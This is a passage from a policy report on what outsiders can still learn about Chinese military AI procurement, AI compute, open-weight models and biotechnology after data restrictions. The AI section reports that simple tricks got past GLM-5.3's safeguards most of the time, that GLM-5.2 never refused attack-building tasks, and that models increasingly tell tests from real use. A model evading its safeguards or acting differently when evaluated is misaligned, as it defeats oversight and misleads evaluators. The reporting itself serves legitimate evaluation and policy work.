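*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a CSET report, used procurement notices to find out which AI systems the Chinese military was buying. It began with 66,207 records that military units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were marked confidential or secret. Of the public records, 18,354 announced equipment contract awards.

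They searched the titles of those contracts for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. Then they discarded 180 that had little to do with AI. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, had brought up contracts for military education as well as machine learning. This left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the total.

A typical notice has a title, a purchasing organisation, a date and a block of text. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the researchers extracted the supplier's name from 331 notices, the end user from 232 and the price from 205. They also looked up the suppliers' websites and products.

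According to a notice from November 2020, a unit of the Strategic Support Force, then the Chinese military's space and cyber branch, had ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from a company called Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. The company advertised speech-recognition software on its website, and its products used processors from the American firm Nvidia. This suggests that American chips were reaching a Chinese military supplier, though the system the unit ordered may not have contained any.

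Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers in this way and found only 8% of them on American export control and sanctions lists. Most of the 273 were private companies founded after 2010, so an official who watched only the big state-owned arms makers would have missed them.

The report's spending estimate is much weaker. About 41% of China's military budget went to equipment in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. Applying that share to the official 2021 budget of $209 billion gives about $86 billion, 1.9% of which is about $1.6 billion. Fedasiuk and colleagues treated this as a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified. They concluded that China's military spent about as much on AI as America's did.

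But 1.9% is AI's share of contracts by number, not by value. The 205 AI contracts with a known price averaged only $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. The equipment budget also pays for warships and aircraft, so AI's share of spending could be well below 1.9%. The notices are good evidence of who sells what to the Chinese military, but not of how much it spends.

### The closures of 2022 and 2023

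The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a security review of CNKI in June 2022. Cao (2022), in *Cybersecurity review on CNKI underway*, lists the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law among the review's legal grounds. An official said CNKI held a huge amount of personal information and important data on defence, telecommunications, health and other sectors, according to Global Times' *China launches cybersecurity review into online academic database* (2022). Semafor reported that the regulator was also worried about information on major projects and "key technological trends".

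On 17 March 2023, CNKI's operator told foreign subscribers that they would lose access to some databases on 1 April. It cited rules on cross-border data transfers that had taken effect the previous September. Han explains in *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* that these rules require a security review before anyone sends "important" data or large amounts of data out of China. The rules do not forbid foreigners from reading theses. CNKI's *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* presented the suspension as a step towards compliance and gave no end date.

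The CNKI suspension covered theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, including yearbooks and the census, but most journals stayed available. In *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023), four groups of librarians in Europe and North America protested that their members had paid for the material and in some cases owned it permanently. They also asked CNKI to stop deleting index entries for items it had removed. If the entry remains, a researcher knows the document exists and can look for it elsewhere.

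Commercial databases became harder to use at about the same time. The corporate database Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number, and Tianyancha, another one, opened only for users with an internet address in mainland China. Some overseas users lost access to Wind, a leading source of Chinese financial data, and others could not renew their subscriptions. The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had also restricted access to procurement documents, according to a summary by investingLive.

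The legal basis for these other limits is less clear. The China Project links them to the data-transfer rules, but none of the companies answered its questions. The South China Morning Post reported that some research platforms cited only "relevant rules and regulations" when they cut off foreign users. China has separate rules for human genetic data.

### What came back

Access returned in stages, starting in Hong Kong, where Lingnan University Library (2023) announced in July 2023 that its users could download theses again. American universities regained access the following spring. According to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), census data and yearbooks returned in mid-March 2024, and theses were fully restored by April.

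| Source | Change for foreign users in 2023 | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI theses and conference papers | Downloads suspended | Restored by April 2024 |
| CNKI yearbooks and census | Suspended | Restored from March 2024 |
| CNKI patents | Suspended | Still suspended in April 2024 |
| CNKI journals | Mostly unaffected | Open, with some articles missing |
| Qichacha | Chinese phone number required | Still required in mid-2023 |
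| Tianyancha | Mainland internet address required | Still required in mid-2023 |
| Wind | Some users cut off | Still cut off in mid-2023 |

In April 2024, the *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) from East View, CNKI's distributor, still listed CNKI's patent, citation and hospital databases as suspended. It is unclear whether foreigners can use them now. Chinese patents also appear in international databases such as the European Patent Office's Espacenet, so losing access to CNKI's patent database matters less.

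Separately, CNKI took down some journal articles to check their copyright after an antitrust investigation, and they no longer appear in searches. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that CNKI had withheld thousands of articles from foreign users even before 2023.

Other information is no longer published at all, so a foreign subscription cannot recover it. *Researchers grapple with the tightened data landscape in China* (Chen, 2024) reports that a court in Xinjiang stopped publishing data that researchers had used to count Uyghurs sentenced to prison. China has also stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by The Wire China.

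### Did American reports prompt the closures?

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that research by American think tanks had helped prompt China to restrict foreign access to its databases. Its unnamed sources said the think tanks had alarmed senior Chinese officials by using China's public data to study sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between the military and private companies. Bloomberg's *China limits data after US research spurred alarm, WSJ says* names CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as two of them. Both discussed the Journal's report publicly and criticised the restrictions, but neither had inside knowledge of the decision.

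The timing makes the account plausible, since the review of CNKI began eight months after *Harnessed Lightning* came out. The regulator's worry about technological trends also suggests that it had foreign analysts in mind. But China had passed its Data Security Law before that report appeared, so officials were already tightening control over data. Schneider and Zhang (2023) say in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* that the think-tank research helped accelerate this tightening.

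American reports also cannot easily explain all the closures. The closed material included census tables and hospital records, which are of little use in a study of military AI, and libraries in Kyoto and Berlin lost access along with those in California. William Hurst, a Cambridge professor of Chinese development, suspected that officials were worried about documents leaving the country without peer review or state vetting. That would explain why theses and conference papers were closed while journals stayed open, but not why official yearbooks were closed.

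The review ended in September 2023, when the regulator fined CNKI 50 million yuan ($6.9 million) because 14 of its apps had illegally collected personal data, according to Cao (2023), in *Academic database fined for illegal use of info*. The fine had no obvious connection to foreign analysts. Scholars said they could not tell whether the regulator cared about privacy or wanted an excuse for censorship, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese academic database fined over privacy breaches* (2023).

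Of the three views of lost visibility, this case best supports the one that blames China. Chinese regulators and companies closed the databases under Chinese law, and the closures affected people in countries with no part in American research security policy. The case also partly supports the argument for American restrictions, since Fedasiuk and colleagues learned a good deal about military suppliers without any joint project.

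American policy may still have had an indirect effect. A report showing that 92% of a military's AI suppliers are missing from American control lists gives Washington candidates for its next listings. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) used military procurement documents as evidence for chip controls. Chinese supercomputer designers seem to have hidden their machines for fear of losing foreign parts, and Chinese officials who read *Harnessed Lightning* could have concluded that contracts should be hidden too.

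### The risk of publishing

If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, analysts can lose a source by publishing what they learn from it. Intelligence agencies avoid this by keeping their sources secret, but a think tank has to publish to have any influence.

CSET has tried to protect its sources by hiding them. It released the 343 contract notices behind *Harnessed Lightning*, but first removed any text that would show where it had found them. It was more cautious with *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what the military wants, including many tools for detecting American ships and submarines. The study quotes the requests without citing them, because they are sensitive and no longer online. Readers with doubts can contact the researchers,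 but cannot check the quotations themselves.

Some analysts think such caution achieves little. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that someone will eventually use any open data, so researchers should not hold back. He has a point, because one think tank's silence protects a source only if all the others stay silent too. A government can use the same material without publishing anything, which is one argument for a government open-source centre.

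The Chinese military also has a reason to keep publishing contract notices, because commercial companies that have never worked with it need to find them in order to bid. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, after the restrictions began. Nearly 3,800 organisations had bid for them. Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 of the contracts covered by the detailed analysis, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. If the military hid its notices, it would lose some of this competition. It can still take them down once a contract is settled, so analysts have to copy them promptly.

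### Workarounds and their costs

The 2025 CSET study shows that analysts could still identify military suppliers after the closures, though with gaps. Its data lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so McFaul and colleagues could not be certain how purchases had changed over the whole period. To classify firms by ownership, they used public business registrations and what companies reported on their own websites. They acknowledge that many firms they classed as having no state ownership almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

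Individual researchers have found other ways to get access. Some use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in mainland China, though this does not provide the Chinese phone number that Qichacha requires. Others buy files from vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, but they need to read Chinese and may have no original to check the files against. Free international research indexes are a poor substitute for CNKI because they often mislabel Chinese-language articles.

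The legal risks are hard to judge because China's 2023 counter-espionage law covers any documents or data related to national security but does not define national security. Shih warned that even using publicly available information could break the law. In March 2023, before the law changed, Chinese officials detained five employees at the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm. ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026) describes a June 2026 workshop in Berlin where researchers were still working out how to handle such dangers.

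Hurst said scholars had come to rely on CNKI partly because fieldwork in China was getting harder. Taylor Loeb, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, thought losing fieldwork and personal exchanges was more serious than losing the databases, since he expected disciplined researchers to get around the database restrictions. Without the databases, researchers depend more on the people they know in China. Vilma Seeberg, an emerita professor at Kent State University who has done research in China since the 1970s, said that if much more of CNKI closed, scholars would again have to ask contacts there to take risks to send them data.

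## Artificial intelligence: what outsiders can still measure

A foreign analyst who has lost contacts and databases in China can still download many of the country's best AI models and test them. Few other sensitive technologies are so easy to examine from abroad. But testing a model reveals little about the computers used to train it, any better models its developer may be withholding, or how the armed forces use it. American chip controls have given Chinese owners of AI computers reasons to hide them, but Chinese laboratories have kept publishing strong models.

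### What outsiders would want to know

Developers train a model by running an algorithm over a large body of data on thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders learn about the algorithm, the data and the chips in different ways.

| | How outsiders observe it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Company announcements, chip sales, electricity use | Number and type of chips, especially smuggled ones |
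| Algorithms | Papers, technical reports, published code and weights | Methods that developers treat as trade secrets |
| Training data | Technical reports, data suppliers | Most of the contents and their origin |
| Released models | Direct testing | How the model got its abilities |
| Unreleased models | Leaks, company statements, guesses from released models | Nearly everything |
| Military use | Contract notices, military journals | Classified projects and actual deployment |

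Some of these can be checked against each other. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where active parameters are the ones the model uses at any one time and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It also reported about 2.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. Each chip would then have run at about a third of its peak 16-bit speed, which is plausible.

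Anyone can confirm V3's parameter count from the downloaded weights, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figures for training tokens and chip-hours. The chip-hour total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show how much computing the company needed to develop V3.

Outsiders can learn something from trade about the data used to train Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American firms help supply this data.

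Military use is much harder to observe. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It also judged that energy needs and slow response times had so far prevented wide deployment. Contract notices can show what the military has ordered, but not whether soldiers use it or whether it works.

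### Counting China's AI computers

The TOP500 list is a poor guide to AI computers because many owners never submit theirs. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) therefore built their own dataset, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. They counted any group of AI chips on a single campus that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system at the time.

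The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and found more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the pages. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 possible machines, which people then checked by hand. The researchers added machines from the TOP500, company announcements and reports about particular AI models. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for machines in China and Hong Kong.

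Pilz and colleagues do not publish how they found the Chinese machines, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later disappeared or began spreading malware. Like the analysts who study Chinese military contracts, they protect their sources, which makes their work harder to check.

Pilz and colleagues analyzed 470 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of these systems' combined computing power and China about 15%. The researchers compared their dataset with chip production and company holdings, and estimated that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

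#### Why owners might hide them

Pilz and colleagues think American policy gave Chinese owners two reasons for secrecy. The first is fear of sanctions, which also seems to have kept exascale machines off the TOP500. The second is smuggling, since owners who obtained chips in breach of the October 2022 controls have reason not to disclose them. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Even owners of legal chips may prefer to avoid attention from American officials.

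They nevertheless found no lasting drop in their coverage of China. They compared the total 16-bit computing power of the Chinese systems in their dataset with the market research firm IDC's estimate for the whole country. The last column below is calculated from their totals.

| End of year | Dataset (exaflops) | IDC estimate (exaflops) | Coverage | Dataset's share of that year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
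| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% | – |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% | 10% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% | 34% |

Coverage can be low without falling. If owners announced about one-seventh of their capacity both before and after the controls, the dataset would miss most of China's capacity in both periods, but its coverage would not have changed. Owners can also disclose less about a machine without removing it from the total. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, but the machine still counts if its owner gives its speed.

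The yearly growth suggests the effect may have been temporary. In 2023, the first full year of the chip controls, the dataset captured only about 5% of the capacity China added, compared with about a third in 2024. The dip in 2023 is weak evidence, because a few large machines could account for the later jump and Pilz and colleagues often learned of a machine months after it started operating. But it is what one would expect if owners disclosed less after the controls and later became less cautious.

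The comparison also depends on IDC's figures. If IDC's analysts missed the same hidden machines, coverage would look steady no matter how many there were. A hundred thousand smuggled Nvidia H100 chips would provide about 100 exaflops, or nearly a seventh of IDC's total for 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how many such chips that total includes.

American companies' chips are hard to count too. The dataset includes about 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, but under 4% of the AI chips that Google makes for itself and none of Apple's. Among Chinese companies, it includes about 3% of ByteDance's recent Nvidia chips and none of Tencent's. Pilz and colleagues think their overall coverage of the two countries is similar. Sanctions cannot be the main reason that so much Chinese capacity is missing, because much of the capacity of companies that face no sanctions is missing as well.

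#### Estimating from electricity

Large computers are hard to hide completely because they need so much power. Pilz and colleagues estimate a site's peak demand by multiplying the number of chips by the power each draws, then by 2.03 for the other equipment in the servers, and then by a factor for cooling and other losses, which was about 1.1 in 2025. Two hundred thousand H100s at 700 watts each would need about 310 megawatts, close to the 300 megawatts they give for Colossus, the American machine that led in March 2025.

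An analyst can also reverse the calculation and estimate the number of chips from a site's power supply. This works less well in China, where the type of chip is often unknown and Pilz and colleagues could not find the power draw of some domestic designs. It would also fail if developers spread training over many small sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says countries can probably see each other's leading AI projects as long as training requires many thousands of advanced chips working together, but warns that this could change.

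*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security in which the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI. That matches their combined share in Epoch's older dataset. China's own total is much less certain. With coverage of 10 to 20%, the true figure is between five and ten times what Pilz and colleagues found, so one analyst's estimate for China could reasonably be twice another's.

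### Why open weights make Chinese models easy to test

Most of the leading American models run only on their developers' servers or on those of cloud companies they choose. An outsider sends questions and receives answers, while the developer can see the questions, change the model or close the account. A government that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines without telling the developer, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The government can repeat a test exactly, give the model classified material or remove its safeguards.

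The US government does much of this testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a setup error was not lowering the model's performance.

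CAISI combines many tests into one measure with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

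DeepSeek's published results made V4 look about equal to American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two private ones whose answers developers could not easily have used in training. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. A reader relying only on DeepSeek's report would have put China six months closer to the leading American models than CAISI did.

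#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered a newer model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. The scores below are percentages with standard errors.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 (Mythos Preview) |
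| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 2.7 (GPT-5.5) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 (Mythos Preview) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 (Mythos Preview) |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 (Mythos Preview) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 (GPT-5.5) |
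| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 98.7 ± 0.7 (GPT-5.5) |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in mathematics and written science questions but was far behind in hacking and on PortBench, a test that only CAISI holds. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused in the ten tasks that tested whether it would build a software attack.

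#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A test later that month shows that evaluation is easier with the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to users on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

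UK AISI and CAISI could still learn a good deal about Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But the two institutes had to base its overall hacking score on a single test of 41 tasks, so the score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot later published the model's weights and a technical report.

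In its latest assessment, from September, CAISI called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could, and simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

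Others can test the same weights, so readers don't have to trust a competitor or a single government about this. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The Chinese supercomputers hidden from the TOP500 never received such repeated, independent measurement.

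### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually express the gap in months, by finding the American model that a new Chinese one most resembles and counting back to its release. Their answers vary:

- **Overall ability:** CAISI's results imply about eight months for DeepSeek V4 and six for GLM-5.2.
- **Hacking:** UK AISI puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from early and mid-2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3.
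- **A wider range:** *Red Lines* gives three to twelve months.

Small differences in scores can change the estimated lag. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI gives both scores, yet their estimated lags differ by two months. CAISI also changed some of its tests between the two evaluations. The fall from eight months to six is therefore poor evidence that China is catching up, though the British figures, which come from one institute's hacking tests, also suggest that it is.

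Percentages can mislead even more. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%. On tests where every good model scores near the maximum, the gap has to be small. GLM-5.2 was one point behind on school mathematics and 38 points behind on PortBench, so a writer could choose a test to support a claim of either a close race or a large American lead.

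Governments have reasons to choose tests that favor their own country's AI. When CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates", according to NIST. CAISI's later reports are more measured than that statement. Because the Chinese models' weights are public, other laboratories can repeat most of the tests and expose a biased result.

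### What a test of a released model leaves out

Most importantly, outside tests omit models that developers have not released. A six-month lag compares models by their public release dates. If an American company holds back its best model for a year and a Chinese company releases its own at once, the Chinese company is further behind than the lag suggests. It is closer if the Chinese company is the one that delays. Testers cannot correct for this without knowing what unreleased models each company has.

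A score also doesn't show how a model acquired its abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used false accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. The committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. If so, tests overstate what Chinese laboratories could do alone, and their progress should slow when American companies block the accounts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months and names a crackdown on distillation as one cause. Future evaluations could help test the committee's conclusion, although chip controls might cause the same slowdown.

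Tests can also underestimate a model. CAISI limits how much computing each model may use on a task, and a determined government could use more. Its armed forces could train a downloaded model further on secret data or connect it to their own tools, which might make it much more useful to them than the version CAISI tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

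### Are Chinese laboratories becoming more secretive?

Leading Chinese laboratories were still publishing weights by the autumn of 2026, but some were publishing them later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests. Z.ai had reported none for GLM-5.2, so it became more open in this respect.

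Other Chinese models have never been open. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as an online service, and ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed. Foreign testers can still query such a model through its maker's service, but they can't inspect the model itself or keep a copy.

Z.ai is on the Entity List but still publishes its best work, whereas most owners of China's exascale computers have kept quiet about them, probably because the consequences of publishing differ. An entry in a supercomputer ranking can help American officials identify a chip supplier. Published model weights do not, and they attract customers. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it needs foreign attention and has to publish accounts that foreigners can read.

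Chinese policy has favoured openness too. According to the House committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the committee also says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The licences should make little difference to a government that only wants to run tests. A limit on foreign access would matter much more, though foreigners would still have the models they had already downloaded.

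#### Limits on travel

China has restricted its AI researchers more tightly than the release of model weights. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Soon afterwards, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

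Such instructions are rarely public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whom they cover or whether they still apply. They would cut off access to plans and know-how that testing a model cannot reveal. Through the debriefings, the Chinese government also learns about the conversations that Chinese researchers do have with Americans.

### American licences and allied access

Foreign governments also need to see what American laboratories can do, and in June 2026 the US government abruptly reduced their access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Commerce Department order that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Officials were reportedly worried about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

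Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners that month, which restored access for some users but let Washington decide which ones.

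The worldwide shutdown had ended by November 2026, when Anthropic launched a new public model, Claude Fable 5.2. The department may have withdrawn the June order, changed the conditions or licensed the new release. An allied government planning its own tests would want to know which, because a licence can carry limits or expire.

Any government that was using the models to defend its networks lost a defensive tool. One that was using them to follow American progress kept its old results but could no longer repeat its tests or try new ones. It could have kept testing a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller countries as a partial safeguard against losing American ones. If allies follow that advice, some may come to know Chinese models better than American ones.

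China could see less from the start, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services there. Chinese developers who used false accounts would still have learned something about American models, since collecting thousands of answers to copy a model also shows how good it is. When American companies close those accounts to protect their technology, they also make it harder for China to judge what American models can do.

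### When companies keep secrets for their own reasons

Governments cause only part of the secrecy around AI. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies are often vague about the size and number of their computers so that competitors cannot guess their plans. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in Epoch's dataset in 2019 and more than 80% in 2025. Much of the field has therefore moved from public laboratories, which usually announce new machines, to companies, which don't have to. Even the American government may struggle to learn what computers American companies have.

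State restrictions and commercial secrecy usually affect different people. The June order was aimed at foreigners, and the travel warnings applied to Chinese experts. A company that hides its training methods keeps them from everyone, including customers and officials at home. Commercial secrecy would also continue if the two governments lifted every restriction. A Chinese company that says nothing about its chips may fear American sanctions, Chinese competitors, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from its silence alone.

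Companies may also withhold results because publishing them would be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

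According to the news site The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency was able to confirm that the discovery was new and valid because the US government had briefed it. A government without such a briefing knows only that the weaknesses exist and that two American companies have unreleased models that can find them.

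## Biotechnology: genomic data, clinical trials and pathogen research

Governments can download a Chinese AI model and test it, but they have to learn about a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses from its papers, its foreign collaborators and spies. Drug companies are easier to follow because they register trials, look for foreign buyers and apply to foreign regulators. New American rules restrict contact with both Chinese laboratories and companies, though China had already closed off much of its own genetic data.

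### Why biological work is hard to watch

Biological research doesn't need a large plant, as uranium enrichment does, or a great deal of electricity, as training a leading AI model does. A machine that makes strands of DNA to order costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). Congress set up the commission in 2022 to advise it.

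Observers can rarely tell what equipment is for by looking at it. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and scientists may study how a virus adapts to humans either to stop it or to use it as a weapon. This is why Western governments learned so little from satellite photographs of Soviet facilities.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the ban depends on purpose, an inspector might know exactly what a laboratory held and still not know whether it was breaking the treaty. The convention also has no inspectors, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to detect violations while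 exposing defence research and company secrets. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not, and nobody checks the declarations that are submitted.

The commission cites State Department assessments that Russia and North Korea have offensive weapons programmes. The department is less certain about China, where it says some dual-use research may violate the convention.

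Chinese military writing gives some clues about intent. *Chinese Military Thinking at the Crossroads of Biological Security, Biotechnology, and Global Health* (Dale-Huang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) found that military sources increasingly treat biology as important to national security. It suggests that the United States monitor this work with allies and that the U.S. and Chinese militaries talk more about global health. Military journals show what officers are thinking about, but they don't reveal what any laboratory is doing.

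### American limits on data and samples

American officials fear that China could use Americans' genetic data for surveillance or military research. The biotechnology commission's vice chair testified that China treats such data as a national resource and gathers it abroad by legal and illegal means (Rozo 2024). BGI, China's largest sequencing company, sequences DNA at low prices for foreign hospitals and researchers, and may keep access to the results.

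The Justice Department's bulk data rule took effect on 8 April 2025. It bars Americans from giving organisations in countries of concern, or companies those organisations control, access to genomic data on more than 100 people in the United States or other molecular data, such as protein profiles, on more than 1,000. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also limits dealings in ordinary health records, starting at 10,000 people. These restrictions apply even if names have been removed from the data.

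The rule exempts much federally funded research and the clinical data that drug regulators need. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote its own policies for the research it funds. Starting on 4 April, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories. These databases hold records about individual research participants, and Chinese scientists can still read papers that others write using them.

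That September, NIH (2025) announced a policy on biospecimens, such as blood and tissue. Since 24 October 2025, anyone who holds Americans' samples with NIH support may not send them to the six countries, even through someone else. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the policy has no minimum quantity, so sending a single sample seems to break it.

The policy has three exceptions. Holders may send samples when federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises it, or when patients request it for their own care. They may also send them in "rare and compelling circumstances", if a foreign laboratory has expertise that is unavailable elsewhere, the work cannot wait and the donor consents. To use this last exception, an American holder has to know what the best Chinese laboratories can do. Scientists usually learn this by working with those laboratories, and the rest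 of the policy makes such work harder.

In December 2025, NIH proposed putting more data under access controls (NIH, 2025). Scientists with NIH support would have to control access to genomes, protein data, participants' individual trial results and scans of the head, among other things. They could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the risk was very low, or if the law provided for it. Repositories holding the data would have to restrict sharing with countries of concern. If NIH adopts the proposal, Chinese scientists will lose access to some kinds of data that anyone can download today.

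These measures stop data from leaving the United States but do not hide Chinese research from Americans, who may still use whatever Chinese scientists are willing and able to send.

### China's rules on human genetic resources

China began restricting its genetic data long before the United States did. Interim rules from 1998 required permission to send samples abroad. A stricter regulation replaced them in July 2019, and detailed implementing rules followed in July 2023. Both cover genetic "materials", such as blood and tissue, and the "information" that scientists derive from them.

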